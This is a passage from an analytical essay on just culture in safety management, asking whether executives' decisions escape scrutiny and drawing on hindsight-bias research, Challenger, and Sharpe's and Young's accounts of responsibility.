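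Competition is the hardest constraint to assess. Suppose every rival buys the cheap vials and insurers send patients to the cheapest hospital. If the executive alone refuses, her patients may end up at a rival that uses the same vials, and nobody is safer. The substitution test is still useful here, because identical answers from her peers are evidence of a hazard in the terms of competition, just as the anaesthetists' identical slips were evidence of a hazard in the drawer. She cannot change those terms, but a regulator or legislature can, and she could still have asked for a common rule.

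In each case, the constraint moves some responsibility to another person who had a choice. Responsibility could be passed along indefinitely, with the executive pointing to the ministry, the ministry to the treasury and the treasury to the voters. A workable rule is to stop at anyone who knew of the risk, had a safer option and had the authority to take it. More than one person may meet those conditions.

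### Adding managers to the tool

Patrick Hudson, a psychologist at Leiden University, made the best-known attempt to bring managers into the algorithm, in a project with the oil company Shell. His 2004 diagram, which the Global Aviation Information Network reprints, has separate rows for management, supervision and the workforce. For cases where staff cannot follow a procedure and still get the job done, the diagram includes the question "How were poor procedures signed off?" When staff routinely ignore a rule, people at all levels receive coaching for condoning it.

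In *Meeting Expectations*, Hudson, Vuijk and colleagues (2008) developed this into a fuller model. They objected that Reason's tree puts the worst cases first and gives a lot of space to discipline. Workers on one offshore installation called the tree "Seven ways to get yourself sacked". They also found it unfair that managers were responsible only for fixing problems that a worker's breach had already exposed.

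Hudson and colleagues' main example is BP's refinery in Texas City. After two major accidents in spring 2004, its managers introduced a just culture policy and a compliance programme, and the head of the site wanted a "culture of discipline". The refinery had a disastrous explosion the following year. Hudson and colleagues claim only that the policy did not appear to prevent the accident, and one case cannot show that it made things worse. They add that use of the model contributed directly to another accident, which they do not name, and that one of the victims was on a final warning.

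Hudson and colleagues argue that when staff break a rule, line managers either know and condone it or do not know because they do not want to find out, and that both deserve scrutiny. This addresses one weakness of the substitution test, because a manager cannot excuse her ignorance by showing that other managers are equally ignorant. It also changes how the model treats shortcuts that workers take for the company's benefit. Hudson and colleagues cite research in which most violations by railway shunters were attempts to get the job done. If managers tolerate such shortcuts, the model provides for consequences for the managers as well as the worker, or even instead of the worker.

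The model therefore pairs each type of behaviour with a consequence for the individual and another for the line manager, including rewards for managers whose teams do well. Other organisations have adopted this structure. MWH Treatment, a contractor, asks at least two independent people to follow its flowchart and then consider consequences for both the individual and the line manager.

| Tool | What brings the manager in | Strongest consequence for the manager |
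|---|---|---|
| Hudson's 2004 diagram, in Global Aviation Information Network | A worker's violation | Coaching, or a share of the blame |
| Metro | A worker's error or rule-breaking | Possible discipline for condoning reckless or self-serving breaches |
| Vietnam Airlines | A worker's error or violation | Formal discipline for "reckless supervision practices" if staff repeatedly break rules for the company's benefit |
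| Parlett | A worker's unsafe act | Action by the manager's own manager, under a table of consequences |

These tools require more of managers than Reason's tree does, but they still start with something a worker did. In the vial case, several anaesthetists had made the same slip, which Vietnam Airlines would call a group routine mistake. The whole team would be coached, and its manager, the head of anaesthetics, would get a worse appraisal "for not addressing clear problems in own area". Under Parlett's guide, the head's own manager would also have to act, but as a reviewer. The executive is further up, and there was no rule-breaking below her that she could have condoned. Her own lawful decision created the hazard, and the tools have no row for decisions of that kind.

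Metro's model has the same gap. In one of its examples, an employee takes a shortcut because a manager keeps asking how soon the train can be back in service. The manager receives coaching on keeping performance targets from overriding safety, but the flowchart does not lead the assessor to the person who set the targets.

Hudson's question about who signed off a poor procedure comes closest to filling this gap, because it leads from a bad rule to a particular person. A similar question about the vials would lead to the executive's signature and the letter on her desk. But Hudson's question is only a prompt for managers, with no test for judging the person who signed. Baines combined Reason's and Hudson's models in his aviation toolkit but left the management rows out of the new flowchart. His review teams ask what needs to change at "an individual level" and "an organisational level", so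 the executive is again treated as part of the organisation.

The evidence for Hudson's model mostly concerns how well people sort behaviour. Citing a co-author's master's thesis, Hudson and colleagues report that about 20 minutes of training raised assessors' accuracy from below 50 to above 85 per cent. They also report that trade unions received the model well, and they expect resistance from managers who have so far "escaped scrutiny". They give no figures on how often a manager faced consequences.

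Cooper goes further and asks whether culpability models would be better applied to managers. In support, he claims that managerial behaviour causes 80 per cent of process safety disasters, citing only his own book. Even if the figure is right, applying the same questions to managers would not be enough, because the invented executive has already answered them and was cleared.

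## Do just culture policies leave managers unexamined in practice?

The executive in the vial case is invented, so her acquittal shows only what the tools allow. Critics who say that real organisations spare their managers may mean that employers still punish frontline staff, that nobody investigates managers' choices, or that someone investigates those choices but imposes no sanction. Each claim needs its own evidence. A hospital that punishes its nurses, for example, could treat its managers just as harshly.

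There is little field evidence. *Restorative Just Culture* (Boskeljon-Horst, Steinmetz and Dekker, 2024) cites one review that found little empirical research on just culture in healthcare and another that found most of the published work theoretical. The existing research mostly concerns the treatment of frontline staff.

### One hospital trust in the Midlands

*How effectively has a Just Culture been adopted?* (Tasker, Jones and Brake, 2023) examined how an English hospital trust handled clinical incidents during the Covid-19 pandemic. The researchers interviewed 13 doctors, five medical students and two managers, and observed five meetings at which staff reviewed incidents and deaths. Of the 20 interviewees, only the two managers and one consultant had heard the term "just culture". Those who had not heard it included two consultants who led investigations for the trust.

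Many of the junior doctors and students feared an investigation. Some expected investigators to neglect organisational factors, and some feared racial discrimination or scapegoating. Four interviewees mentioned Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a trainee paediatrician convicted of manslaughter after a child's death. Three of the nine junior doctors found the first weeks in a new post unnerving because nobody there knew them well enough to vouch for them.

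The meetings were gentler than junior doctors feared. Participants did not name the staff involved, the chair usually began by saying that the aim was not to attribute blame, and people looked for organisational causes. No doctor below consultant grade attended the two trust-wide reviews, so juniors had little chance to see this. Tasker and colleagues suggest that the juniors' insecurities "may not reflect reality within the Trust".

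That may be right, but five meetings are a small sample, and people may choose their words more carefully when researchers are watching. One of the two researchers already advocated just culture. The researchers interviewed no nurses, and they acknowledge that this may have made the culture look better than it was.

### Punishment after an accident

In *Managing accidents using retributive justice mechanisms: When the just culture policy gets done to you*, Heraghty, Rae and Dekker (2020) selected five workplace accidents that had led to retributive treatment and analysed how the people involved perceived their treatment. They found that retributive methods harmed people's mental health, the organisation's learning and its performance, and that the language of the process affected people's willingness to take part. Because of how they selected the accidents, the study shows what retributive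 treatment can do but not how common it is.

A follow-up study shows how hard it can be to give up the power to punish. *Modifying an accident process and its justice system* (Heraghty, Dekker and Rae, 2021) reports on a restorative process that an organisation introduced and later abandoned. According to Ben Hutchinson's published summary of the study, the organisation was a construction joint venture that removed suspension and other punishments from its accident process. People who knew they would not be punished were much more willing to give an honest account. The trial was meant to last 12 months but ended in the eighth, partly because the client's health and safety team wanted to keep the power to punish acts it judged, in hindsight, to be reckless. Hutchinson also reports that people who respond aggressively to accidents can gain a reputation as leaders, even when their approach damages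 safety.

*How to Implement a Restorative Just Culture and Learning Reviews* (Sterkman and Dekker, 2022) describes "cardinal rules" in the energy industry that demand unconditional compliance. Workers caught breaking one can lose their jobs or be refused further work.

These studies support the claim that some organisations still punish frontline staff, including under policies meant to be just. They cannot show how often this happens or whether the policies made it more or less common. Dekker, a leading advocate of the restorative alternative, co-authored all three. Studies by researchers with no stake in that alternative would be more persuasive, though his involvement does not make the findings wrong.

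### What staff expect

Surveys reach far more people but measure something different. *NHS Staff Survey results 2025* (NHS Providers, 2026) reports that 766,285 people, about 49 per cent of the workforce, responded to the autumn 2025 survey. According to Patient Safety Learning, a charity, 86 per cent of respondents said their organisation encouraged staff to report errors, near misses and incidents, but 41 per cent could not say with confidence that their organisation would treat them fairly if they were involved in one.

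*Building a Just Culture in Healthcare* (Hughes, 2023) describes a similar gap in Ireland's public health service. In 2021, 80 per cent of its surveyed staff felt encouraged to report, while 56 per cent agreed that the people involved were treated fairly. In both countries, the gap was roughly 25 percentage points. Many employees evidently feel encouraged to report but are not quite convinced that the people involved will be treated fairly.

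These surveys measure beliefs, and the Midlands study suggests that beliefs can be more pessimistic than practice warrants. The English figure also appears to include people who were unsure. Both surveys' totals combine managers with other staff, such as porters and surgeons, so they cannot show whether managers expect better treatment than the people they manage.

### Does rank change the treatment?

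Terry von Thaden and colleagues found the gap between US doctors and nurses in a survey of almost 2,000 staff at 12 healthcare facilities, published in 2006. Non-clinical staff came between the two professions. Dekker and the anthropologist James Nyce summarised the survey in 2013. Respondents were fairly positive about reporting and feedback and least positive about accountability. In intensive care, surgery and emergency departments, every group except doctors viewed its organisation's just culture negatively. Many staff believed that discipline depended on who had made the error.

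Dekker and Nyce conclude that justice depends on a person's place in the hierarchy, and that an algorithm is more likely to legitimise this than to remove it. But the survey measured perceptions and did not compare how hospitals treated a doctor and a nurse who had done the same thing. It also provides little evidence about executives, since "non-clinical staff" can include anyone from a receptionist to a finance director.

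Dekker gave PSNet another possible explanation. If US hospitals do treat nurses more harshly than doctors, he thought it was partly because they often employ their nurses but not their doctors, who visit or work under contract. "You can't fire them," he said of the doctors. If hierarchy protects people, executives should be the safest people in the hospital. But if employment status matters more, an executive whom the board can dismiss may be more exposed than a visiting surgeon. The fears of the junior doctors in the Midlands fit both explanations, because those doctors were both junior and employees.

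Reporting systems can also give junior staff some power over senior colleagues. Dekker said he had seen nurses in several countries threaten to report doctors who would not do things their way, though he regarded this as an abuse of the system.

The case of Kimberly Hiatt, a nurse at Seattle Children's Hospital, shows how severe the consequences of an error can be for someone with little power. She gave a child an overdose of calcium chloride, and the child died. The hospital suspended and then dismissed her, and she regained her licence only under onerous conditions. She never found another nursing job, and seven months after the child's death she killed herself. Dekker says it later became very difficult to connect her actions to the death. He and Nyce do not say the hospital was following a just culture policy, so the case does not show how such a policy works.

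### Decisions above the ward

None of this shows whether anyone examines managers' choices. Staff at the Midlands trust did discuss organisational factors, including some at team and directorate level, but people can discuss such factors without tracing them to anyone's decision. For example, they can record that a ward was short of nurses and agree on an action without asking who set the staffing level, what that person knew or what else they could have done. The rule against naming people would then protect the manager as well as the nurse.

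This may be sensible in a meeting intended for learning, but someone would have to ask those questions elsewhere. The trust chose each investigator from the directorate handling the incident, and not all investigators had formal training. An investigator who wanted to question a staffing decision might therefore have had to question their own boss. Executive oversight brought more senior people into the most serious cases, but as overseers rather than investigators.

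NHS England's *Insights from a Just Culture in practice focus group* (2021) also describes how executives should question others. When a report attributes an incident to human error, they ask how the potential for that error could be designed out. This is a better question than who made the mistake, and it could lead to the packaging of the vials. One participant thought it "incredibly important" that executives could scrutinise without intimidating. Someone else would have to question the executives' own purchasing decisions.

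A common definition of just culture makes this gap easy to miss. Hughes quotes Paradiso and Sweeney, who in 2019 defined it as holding organisations accountable for the systems they design and employees accountable for the choices they make. The purchase of the vials was both part of the hospital's system and the executive's choice. If her colleagues treat it only as part of the system, the hospital is accountable and she is not.

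Some of the seven cases that Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues compared come closer to showing the problem. Five of the seven were from the Dutch defence organisation. In one, a supervisor ordered an air transport specialist to send dangerous goods that were neither properly packed nor labelled. The specialist pointed this out six times, but the load was sent anyway. After an inspection at the destination, the specialist received 15 fines of up to €1,500 each, which were later rescinded. In another, flight crews complained for five years about fatigue from sleeping in tents during training missions. They felt nobody took them seriously, and they were eventually threatened with career consequences if they did not drop the subject.

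In these cases, people in authority persisted with a risk after their staff had warned them, and the staff faced penalties or threats. This does not prove that nobody later examined the supervisor or the commanders. Two of the researchers had observed or facilitated the aftermath of the incidents, and they were studying what helps or hinders a restorative response, not how often managers are examined.

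They also found that leaders feel pressure to punish, because hierarchical organisations value decisiveness and a firm response can help a leader's career. This gives a manager a motive to punish a subordinate but no comparable motive to open an inquiry into her own orders.

On this evidence, it is plausible but not established that managers' choices often go uninvestigated. To test this directly, researchers would take a sample of accident reports, identify the management decisions that contributed to the accidents, and check whether investigators had questioned the people who made them. None of these studies was designed to do that.

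There is even less evidence that managers are investigated and then spared consequences. To test this, researchers would have to track what happened to managers whose decisions an investigation had criticised. This claim and the claim that managers are rarely investigated may each be true in different organisations, but they cannot both describe the usual case.

### When to stop looking

There is a respectable argument against tracing every accident back to the boardroom. James Reason did more than most people to direct investigators' attention to the blunt end, but he also wrote an essay asking whether they were searching too widely for causes. An investigator who goes back far enough will always find a budget decision. A savings target may also lie behind thousands of shifts on which nobody is hurt, so it does little to explain why a patient died on a particular day.

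Looking too hard for organisational causes can also do harm. One of Tasker and colleagues' interviewees said that managers at another trust had responded to an incident by changing the organisation's procedures, which made the work more convoluted, when they should have trained one person. At one of the meetings the researchers observed, participants took care to avoid inappropriate changes like this.

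This is a good reason for an investigator of a single death to concentrate on immediate causes, but a weaker reason to leave the executive's decision unexamined. Each investigator may reasonably treat the purchase of the vials as background. Someone has to examine the purchase across all the operations it affects, and a system that examines conduct only after an accident may never assign anyone to do so.

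### Leaders who lose their jobs

Defenders of senior managers reply that boards and ministers are quick to remove chief executives after a scandal. If so, these leaders may be punished without an investigation, and a chief executive forced out within a week gets less of a hearing than a nurse whose case goes through a decision tree.

Short average tenures among NHS chief executives would not by themselves show that executives are held to account for safety failures, because they could also reflect retirements, promotions and mergers. A fair test would establish whether each person left because of a safety failure, whether anyone had first examined their role in it, and whether they soon found a comparable job. An executive who leaves with a settlement and runs another hospital a year later has lost much less than Hiatt did. An executive whose career ends because of a predecessor's decision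 has a legitimate grievance.

A board can also remove a leader without examining the decision. If the board in the vial case dismissed its chief operating officer on the day the death became public, her successor would inherit the savings target, the supplier and the contract. Unless someone had asked why she signed the contract, her successor might well renew it.

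## Are hindsight bias and local rationality fair defences for executives?

If the board in the vial case asked its chief operating officer why she signed the contract, she could defend herself in two ways. She could say that the death looks predictable only because of hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome as more foreseeable once one knows that it happened. She could also say that signing made sense to her, given her savings target and everything else she had to decide that month. This defence appeals to local rationality, the principle that people's decisions made sense to them given their knowledge, goals and pressures at the time. Just culture offers both defences to nurses and pilots. Good experimental evidence supports the first, and some of it comes from people whose job is to judge company directors.

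### Knowing how it ended

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, students in Israel read a short passage about an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some students were told no outcome, while the others read an extra sentence that presented one of four possible outcomes as true. All of them then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the passage. On average, students who were told no outcome gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance, while those told that the British had won gave it 57 per cent.

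That was the largest gap in the study, but all 24 comparisons went in the same direction, with an average difference of 10.8 percentage points. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed the British had won rated this fact 5.8 out of 7 for relevance, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1.

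Fischhoff then asked other students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. The average gap shrank only to 9.2 points. When he asked another group to guess the answers of students who did not know the outcome, the gap was 8.7 points. Neither reduction was statistically significant. A board member who sincerely promises to put the patient's death out of mind will therefore probably fail.

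Attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) found a fairly large effect (0.60 standard deviations) among 890 participants. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, with a pooled effect of only 0.12. The other failure, from 2024, has a similar title and a nearly identical summary, so the two may report the same data. Strohmaier, Pluut and colleagues (2020), in *Hindsight bias and outcome bias in judging directors’ liability*, cite two older meta-analyses with average effects of 0.35 and 0.39. The bias is probably real and moderate in size, but it does not appear reliably across stories and groups of people.

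*Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) tested hindsight bias in judgments of negligence, which Fischhoff's war story did not involve. Participants considered whether a city should pay for precautions to protect a riverside property owner from flooding. One group considered the evidence as if at an administrative hearing before any flood, and three-quarters of them concluded that a flood was too unlikely to justify further precautions. Another group considered parallel evidence as if at a trial after a flood, and a majority found the city negligent for not taking those precautions.

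According to *When A Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023), a third group of jurors attended the same trial, but at the end of the slide show a judge warned them that it is difficult to estimate the likelihood of something they knew had happened. The warning made no significant difference. In *Mitigating Hindsight Bias*, Conklin (2022) quotes a similar conclusion from a study of lawsuits against auditors, that attempts to find effective remedies were "largely unsuccessful".

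### A director on trial

Experienced professionals might do better than students and mock jurors. Strohmaier and colleagues tested this on members of European and worldwide associations of insolvency specialists, more than 80 per cent of whom investigated or decided on liability in their work. Participants read about a struggling company whose new chief executive proposed a risky rescue plan. In the first study, half also read that the company had gone bankrupt, its staff had lost their jobs and some suppliers had failed as a result. The second study added a group who read that the plan had worked.

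The researchers looked for hindsight bias in the estimates of how likely bankruptcy had been. They also looked for outcome bias, which Baron and Hershey described in 1988. People with this bias think worse of the same decision when it turns out badly. The two biases are separate, since someone could estimate the risk correctly and still think less of the plan because it failed.

| Judgment | Outcome unknown | Company went bankrupt |
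|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (633 people): badness of the plan, 1 to 11 | 4.83 | 6.19 |
| Study 1: likelihood of bankruptcy | 48.5% | 52.1% |
| Study 1: chief executive's legal responsibility, 1 to 7 | 2.39 | 2.82 |
| Study 2 (836 people in three groups): badness of the plan, 1 to 7 | 3.63 | 4.46 |
| Study 2: likelihood of bankruptcy | 34.0% | 41.9% |
| Study 2: chief executive's legal responsibility, 1 to 7 | 3.28 | 3.32 |

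Participants clearly judged the plan more harshly when they knew the company had gone bankrupt. In the second study, this knowledge moved the average verdict from slightly good to slightly bad, while the average among those who read that the company had survived improved to 2.53. The effect on judgements of legal responsibility was much weaker, small in the first study and absent in the second. Even participants who knew about the bankruptcy tended to disagree that the chief executive was legally responsible.

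Strohmaier and colleagues suggest two reasons why the effect disappeared. In the second study, people who did not know the outcome had to imagine the bankruptcy before answering the question about responsibility, so both groups had the same disaster in mind. The researchers had also dropped a question about negligence. An executive can fairly cite these studies as evidence that professionals will think less of her judgement after a disaster, but not as evidence that they will wrongly hold her liable.

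Other research on professionals is mixed too. Strohmaier and colleagues cite several studies in which hindsight affected judges, one in which judges ignored the outcome of a police search, and one in which hindsight affected judges less than mock jurors. Participants also judged the chief executive on their own, without colleagues to correct them or a lawyer to speak for him.

### When the outcome is evidence

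An investigator can learn something from a bad outcome. Fischhoff conceded this with the example of an imaginary judge who has seen the Gurkhas win two of four identical wars. If they win the next one, the judge may properly raise the estimated chance of a Gurkha victory above 50 per cent. The philosopher Brian Hedden goes further, arguing that the empirical evidence for hindsight bias is largely misguided. A reply, *Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias*, objects that the researchers he criticises often recognise the principles behind his argument. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, criticises courts for having no consistent approach to using outcomes as evidence about the quality of a decision.

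In the vial example, suppose the chief pharmacist had given the earlier estimate of one mix-up in 50,000 operations, which made at least one almost certain within three years. Suppose the executive believed the figure was one in ten million, which would put the chance under 2 per cent. A mix-up would then be strong evidence that the pharmacist's estimate was closer to the truth, but much weaker evidence that the executive was careless, because careful people also make wrong estimates. To judge her care, an investigator has to find out where her figure came from.

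People tend to merge these two questions. In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń ran ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 participants. When an act ended in harm, participants thought harm had been more likely all along, so they judged the person more negligent.

### The law's answer for directors

US company law already protects directors from much hindsight bias. Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. A claimant who cannot rebut that presumption usually loses, however badly the decision turned out. Strohmaier and colleagues quote the courts' reasoning that "after the fact litigation is a most imperfect device" for evaluating business decisions.

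Judges applying the rule examine how directors decided. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found directors grossly negligent for approving the sale of their company after a meeting of about two hours, with very little information about what it was worth. The court reached this finding even though the price was well above the market price of the shares. If the directors had prepared properly, a bad outcome would not have made them negligent.

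A surgeon sued for negligence gets no such presumption, so directors have a stronger legal defence against hindsight than the frontline staff for whom just culture was designed. But the rule mainly covers claims that directors mismanaged the company. It was a response to shareholders who had lost money on a risk they chose to take when they bought shares. The patient in the vial case did not choose the packaging and did not benefit from the saving. A hospital board can adopt the rule's focus on process without its generous presumption.

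### Reasons that came from above

The argument for extending local rationality to executives starts from consistency. Dekker notes in parentheses that managers may themselves have received the conflicting goals they pass on, which implies that an investigator should ask them the same sympathetic questions as everyone else.

In *Conflicts between Learning and Accountability in Patient Safety*, Woods (2005) describes a nuclear power plant where managers ordered staff to follow all written procedures word for word. The procedures were incomplete and sometimes contradicted each other, so operators who obeyed could fail to get the job done, and those who improvised could face blame if something went wrong. Woods uses the example to explain the operators' position, but the managers' order also made sense from where they stood, even if it may have looked foolish to an operator. After the accident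 at Three Mile Island, the US nuclear regulator had encouraged utilities to write detailed procedures, and people regarded strict adherence as the way to prevent human error.

There is also a practical argument for these defences, because an investigator who decides that an executive was simply greedy or stupid has no reason to study the pressures the next executive will also face. Fischhoff called it "both unfair and self-defeating" to castigate people who err in fallible systems without doing something to improve those systems, and his reasoning is not limited to junior staff.

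The loss of the space shuttle Challenger is the strongest case for the defence. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch the next morning because they feared that the rubber seals in the booster joints would fail in the cold. NASA managers challenged their data, Thiokol's managers withdrew the objection, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board. The managers seem, to almost anyone who knows the outcome, to have risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule.

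The sociologist Diane Vaughan rejected that explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found that engineers and managers had seen damage to the seals on earlier flights, analysed it, and repeatedly accepted it as a tolerable risk under NASA's own procedures, a process she called the normalisation of deviance. On the eve of the launch, the engineers' data looked ambiguous because the worst leak past a seal had followed the coldest launch, but another leak had occurred on a warm day. The managers expected objections to be backed by firm numbers, which the engineers did not have. In Vaughan's account, the managers followed the rules of their workplace and did not believe they were sending the crew to their deaths.

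Her account is a persuasive explanation, and it should make anyone cautious about calling those managers reckless. It is less useful as a defence of the people above them. Vaughan traced much of the pressure on the launch schedule to decisions by Congress, the White House and NASA's leaders. The presidential commission on the accident found that the officials who made the final decision to launch did not know about the engineers' original objection. Those officials could truthfully say that launching made sense given what they knew, but they were responsible for an organisation where such an objection could fail to reach them.

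### Knowledge that executives can buy or avoid

Local rationality explains what people did, but it cannot excuse anyone by itself, because almost every decision, including most frauds, made sense to the person who took it. It becomes an excuse when the person could not reasonably have known more or eased the pressure they were under. This is usually true of an anaesthetist in the middle of an operation, but an executive has to show that it was true of them.

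An executive can often find out more before deciding. The chief operating officer could have paid for a trial before she signed, with anaesthetists using the new vials in simulated operations while someone counted the mix-ups. If she decided without that information, her ignorance resulted partly from how she chose to spend the hospital's money. This argument has limits, because no executive can commission a trial for every purchase, but it becomes stronger as the possible harm grows and the cost of finding out falls.

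Executives also create some of the conditions that make other people's choices look reasonable. Woods writes that organisations influence the trade-offs practitioners face and the means they have to resolve them. The operators at the nuclear plant could not change the order about procedures, but their managers could have kept the written procedures and added a quick way to get permission to depart from them. Pressure from the regulator explains why the managers wanted strict rules, but not why they left operators with no workable way to handle exceptions.

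Hindsight can also favour executives. Woods observes that it makes it easy to play down the organisation's contribution and pursue only the people closest to the accident. After the death in the operating theatre, it seems obvious that the anaesthetist should have read the label, but the contract, signed three years earlier in another building, is much harder to connect with the death. An executive who asks a board to correct for hindsight when judging them should expect it to do the same for the anaesthetist.

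Finally, executives can prevent bad news from reaching them. A chief executive who responds to it with anger, or asks for summaries with only green and amber ratings, will eventually know less than her staff. Hudson and colleagues similarly suspected that some line managers remain unaware of rule-breaking because they do not want to discover it. Accepting local rationality as a defence for everyone who lacked information would reward this behaviour.

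The criminal law has a partial answer in the doctrine of wilful blindness, which treats people who deliberately avoid confirming a fact as if they knew it. The US Supreme Court applied the doctrine to a civil patent dispute in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). It held that the person must believe there is a high probability that the fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. An executive who suspects that the vials are dangerous and cancels the pharmacist's presentation for that reason would meet both requirements.

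Executives' ignorance is usually less specific than that. An executive who has discouraged bad news for ten years may have no particular suspicion about any vial, and so would not be wilfully blind in the court's sense. An organisation or legal system can hold her accountable only if it imposes a duty to seek out serious risks, such as the duty of oversight that some company directors owe.

### The record made beforehand

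Most of these difficulties concern what people can reconstruct after an accident. A fairer test would rely on what the executive and her colleagues wrote before it, when nobody knew the outcome. An assessor would look in those documents for the warnings she received, the options she considered and the reasons she gave for her choice. Courts already consider similar evidence under the business judgment rule, but the assessor would be judging a risk to other people's lives and would not start from a presumption in the executive's favour.

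Written records do not automatically remove hindsight bias, because somebody has to choose which documents to read. In Fischhoff's experiment, knowing the outcome changed which facts seemed relevant. He quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter on the American failure to foresee the attack on Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." Suppose the executive received 200 written safety warnings that year, most as urgent as the pharmacist's, and nearly all of the feared accidents never happened. An assessor who reads only the pharmacist's letter will think the executive ignored an alarm. One who reads all 200 may think she had no practical way to tell which to act on, or may find that this letter was unusually specific and easy to act on.

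The assessor should therefore read the file as it stood on the day of the decision, along with other warnings from the same period, ideally without knowing the outcome. A board could send the papers to executives at other hospitals, without mentioning the death, and ask whether the decision was acceptable. Withholding the outcome would also improve the substitution test, in which peers normally know that something has gone wrong. This would be difficult after a famous disaster, but most hospital deaths are not widely known. The board should ask whether the decision was acceptable, rather than whether the executives would have done the same, because a whole industry may share a bad habit, as with the cheap vials.

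Executives who know about the test will write with it in mind. Woods warns that some forms of accountability increase self-justification, or lead people to prefer options that are easier to justify. A hospital could end up with persuasive memoranda defending bad decisions. Assessors can guard against this by giving credit only for reasons specific enough to check, such as an estimate, a price or a review date, and by comparing them with budgets and emails from the time. They should give no credit for general claims such as "all risks were carefully considered".

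Missing records are a harder problem, because executives will learn not to keep records if assessors treat a missing one as neutral. An assessor can reasonably hold a missing record against someone who had the time, staff and responsibility to make one. The same rule would be unreasonable for an anaesthetist, who cannot write down their reasoning before picking up each vial.

### Two executives, one outcome

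Imagine that Okafor and Price are chief operating officers of two hospital groups of the same size, and that each faces the choice in the vial case. Each receives a letter from the chief pharmacist and signs the contract. In the third year, a patient in each group dies after the same slip.

| What the assessor looks for | Okafor's file | Price's file |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | The letter, and the pharmacist's estimate of one mix-up in 50,000 operations, which she had asked for | The letter, and an email asking him to raise such matters by telephone |
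| Options | The old supplier, which had twice run out of the reversal drug; the new vials alone; the new vials with separate storage at £40,000 a year | None |
| Reasons | Another shortage would endanger more patients than the new vials, provided that every theatre stored them separately; review after six months | "Savings target" |

Okafor's pharmacist expected separate storage to prevent nine mix-ups in ten. That would reduce the expected number over three years from 3.6 to 0.36, and the chance of at least one from about 97 per cent to about 30 per cent. Okafor accepted a serious risk, and a board might still decide that she overestimated the danger of a shortage. But she could fairly ask the board to allow for hindsight bias, because the file records her reasoned choice between two dangers she and the pharmacist had identified in advance.

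The same defence does little for Price. The pharmacist predicted the mix-up in a letter written before the contract, so foreseeing it did not require hindsight. Price can truthfully say that he had a savings target, which may lead the board to examine its own part. He cannot easily say that he lacked information, since he asked for no estimate and discouraged people from putting later warnings in writing. The email alone would not establish wilful blindness, because Price might prefer telephone calls, but it is a good reason for the assessor to ask the pharmacist what he said in those calls.

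A lawyer for the patient's family would probably prefer Okafor's file. In it she acknowledges the danger, estimates it and goes ahead, and a jury could find that more callous than Price's silence. A board that wants its executives to write as Okafor did would have to tell them in advance that it will judge a missing record more harshly than a candid one, and keep its word when newspapers obtain a candid record.

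## What is forward-looking accountability, and when does it bind anyone?

After reading the two files, a board might excuse Okafor and blame Price. Either way, the same vials would be in the drawers, and someone in each hospital group would still have to decide whether to replace them, find the money and make sure it happens. Forward-looking accountability makes a person responsible for specified action to repair harm and prevent its recurrence, whether or not they were to blame for it. Its advocates explain well why people in senior roles have such duties, but say much less about what should happen when someone accepts a duty and does not carry it out.

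### Sharpe's two senses of responsibility

Dekker took the idea of forward-looking accountability from the ethicist Virginia Sharpe. In *Promoting Patient Safety*, Sharpe (2003) was responding to a report in which the US Institute of Medicine said that medical error killed as many as 98,000 Americans a year and that the remedy lay mostly in better systems. Many people feared that staff would now blame "the system" for everything. Woods quotes the chair of a nursing board who objected, "I believe a system is created and perpetuated by people."

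Sharpe replied that people use the word "responsible" in two ways. They use it in the backward-looking sense to blame someone for an outcome, as in "the nurse was responsible for harming the patient." They use it in the forward-looking sense to describe a role, its obligations and the work of setting and meeting goals, as in "parents are responsible for their child's welfare." This second sense applies even when nothing has gone wrong.

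Each sense of accountability makes different facts relevant. In a malpractice case, an error matters only if it caused harm, so a lawyer would have no use for the harmless mix-ups that other anaesthetists had kept to themselves. But those mix-ups are the most useful facts available to whoever has to prevent the next one.

Traditionally, the duty to help patients, or at least do them no harm, applied only to clinicians. Sharpe extends it to people with "indirect but significant control" over decisions that affect patients, including managers, administrators and boards. On her account, a chief operating officer has this duty because of the job, not because of an unsafe act. A successor who inherits the contract for the vials has the duty from her first day, even though she has done nothing that could be assessed with a culpability algorithm.

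Sharpe limits these duties with the principle that "ought implies can". Because patients often cannot check their own care, she asks them only to give accurate information and follow their treatment as far as possible. Executives bear more of the burden under the same principle. An anaesthetist can report the drawer and perhaps rearrange it, but only someone with authority over purchasing can change the supplier.

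Dekker turned the distinction into a practical question by asking what we should do about the problem and who must make the changes. In one passage he asks who should bear "responsibility" for them, and in another who should bear "liability", which is a stronger word because it implies that somebody could enforce the duty. But his closing advice to organisations is mostly about how to treat practitioners after an incident, who should judge them and how to protect safety data from prosecutors, and none of it obliges a particular manager to make a particular change.

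### Young's social connection model

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young studied harms that have too many contributors to trace to a single decision. *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2005) uses the example of clothing factories. The US retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes through an American importer, which passed the specifications to a Philippine exporter. The exporter hired a contractor, which used many smaller factories and people sewing at home. The workers at the end of the chain had the worst conditions. Factory owners could plausibly say that competition left them little choice, and the companies at the top often had no legal responsibility for the factories.

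Young calls the usual approach the liability model. It assigns responsibility to whoever caused the harm voluntarily and knowingly, and separates that person from everyone else. In her social connection model, everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process shares responsibility for changing it, even if they followed accepted rules, and the rules themselves come under scrutiny. Because nobody can change such a process alone, people can meet this responsibility only by acting with others.

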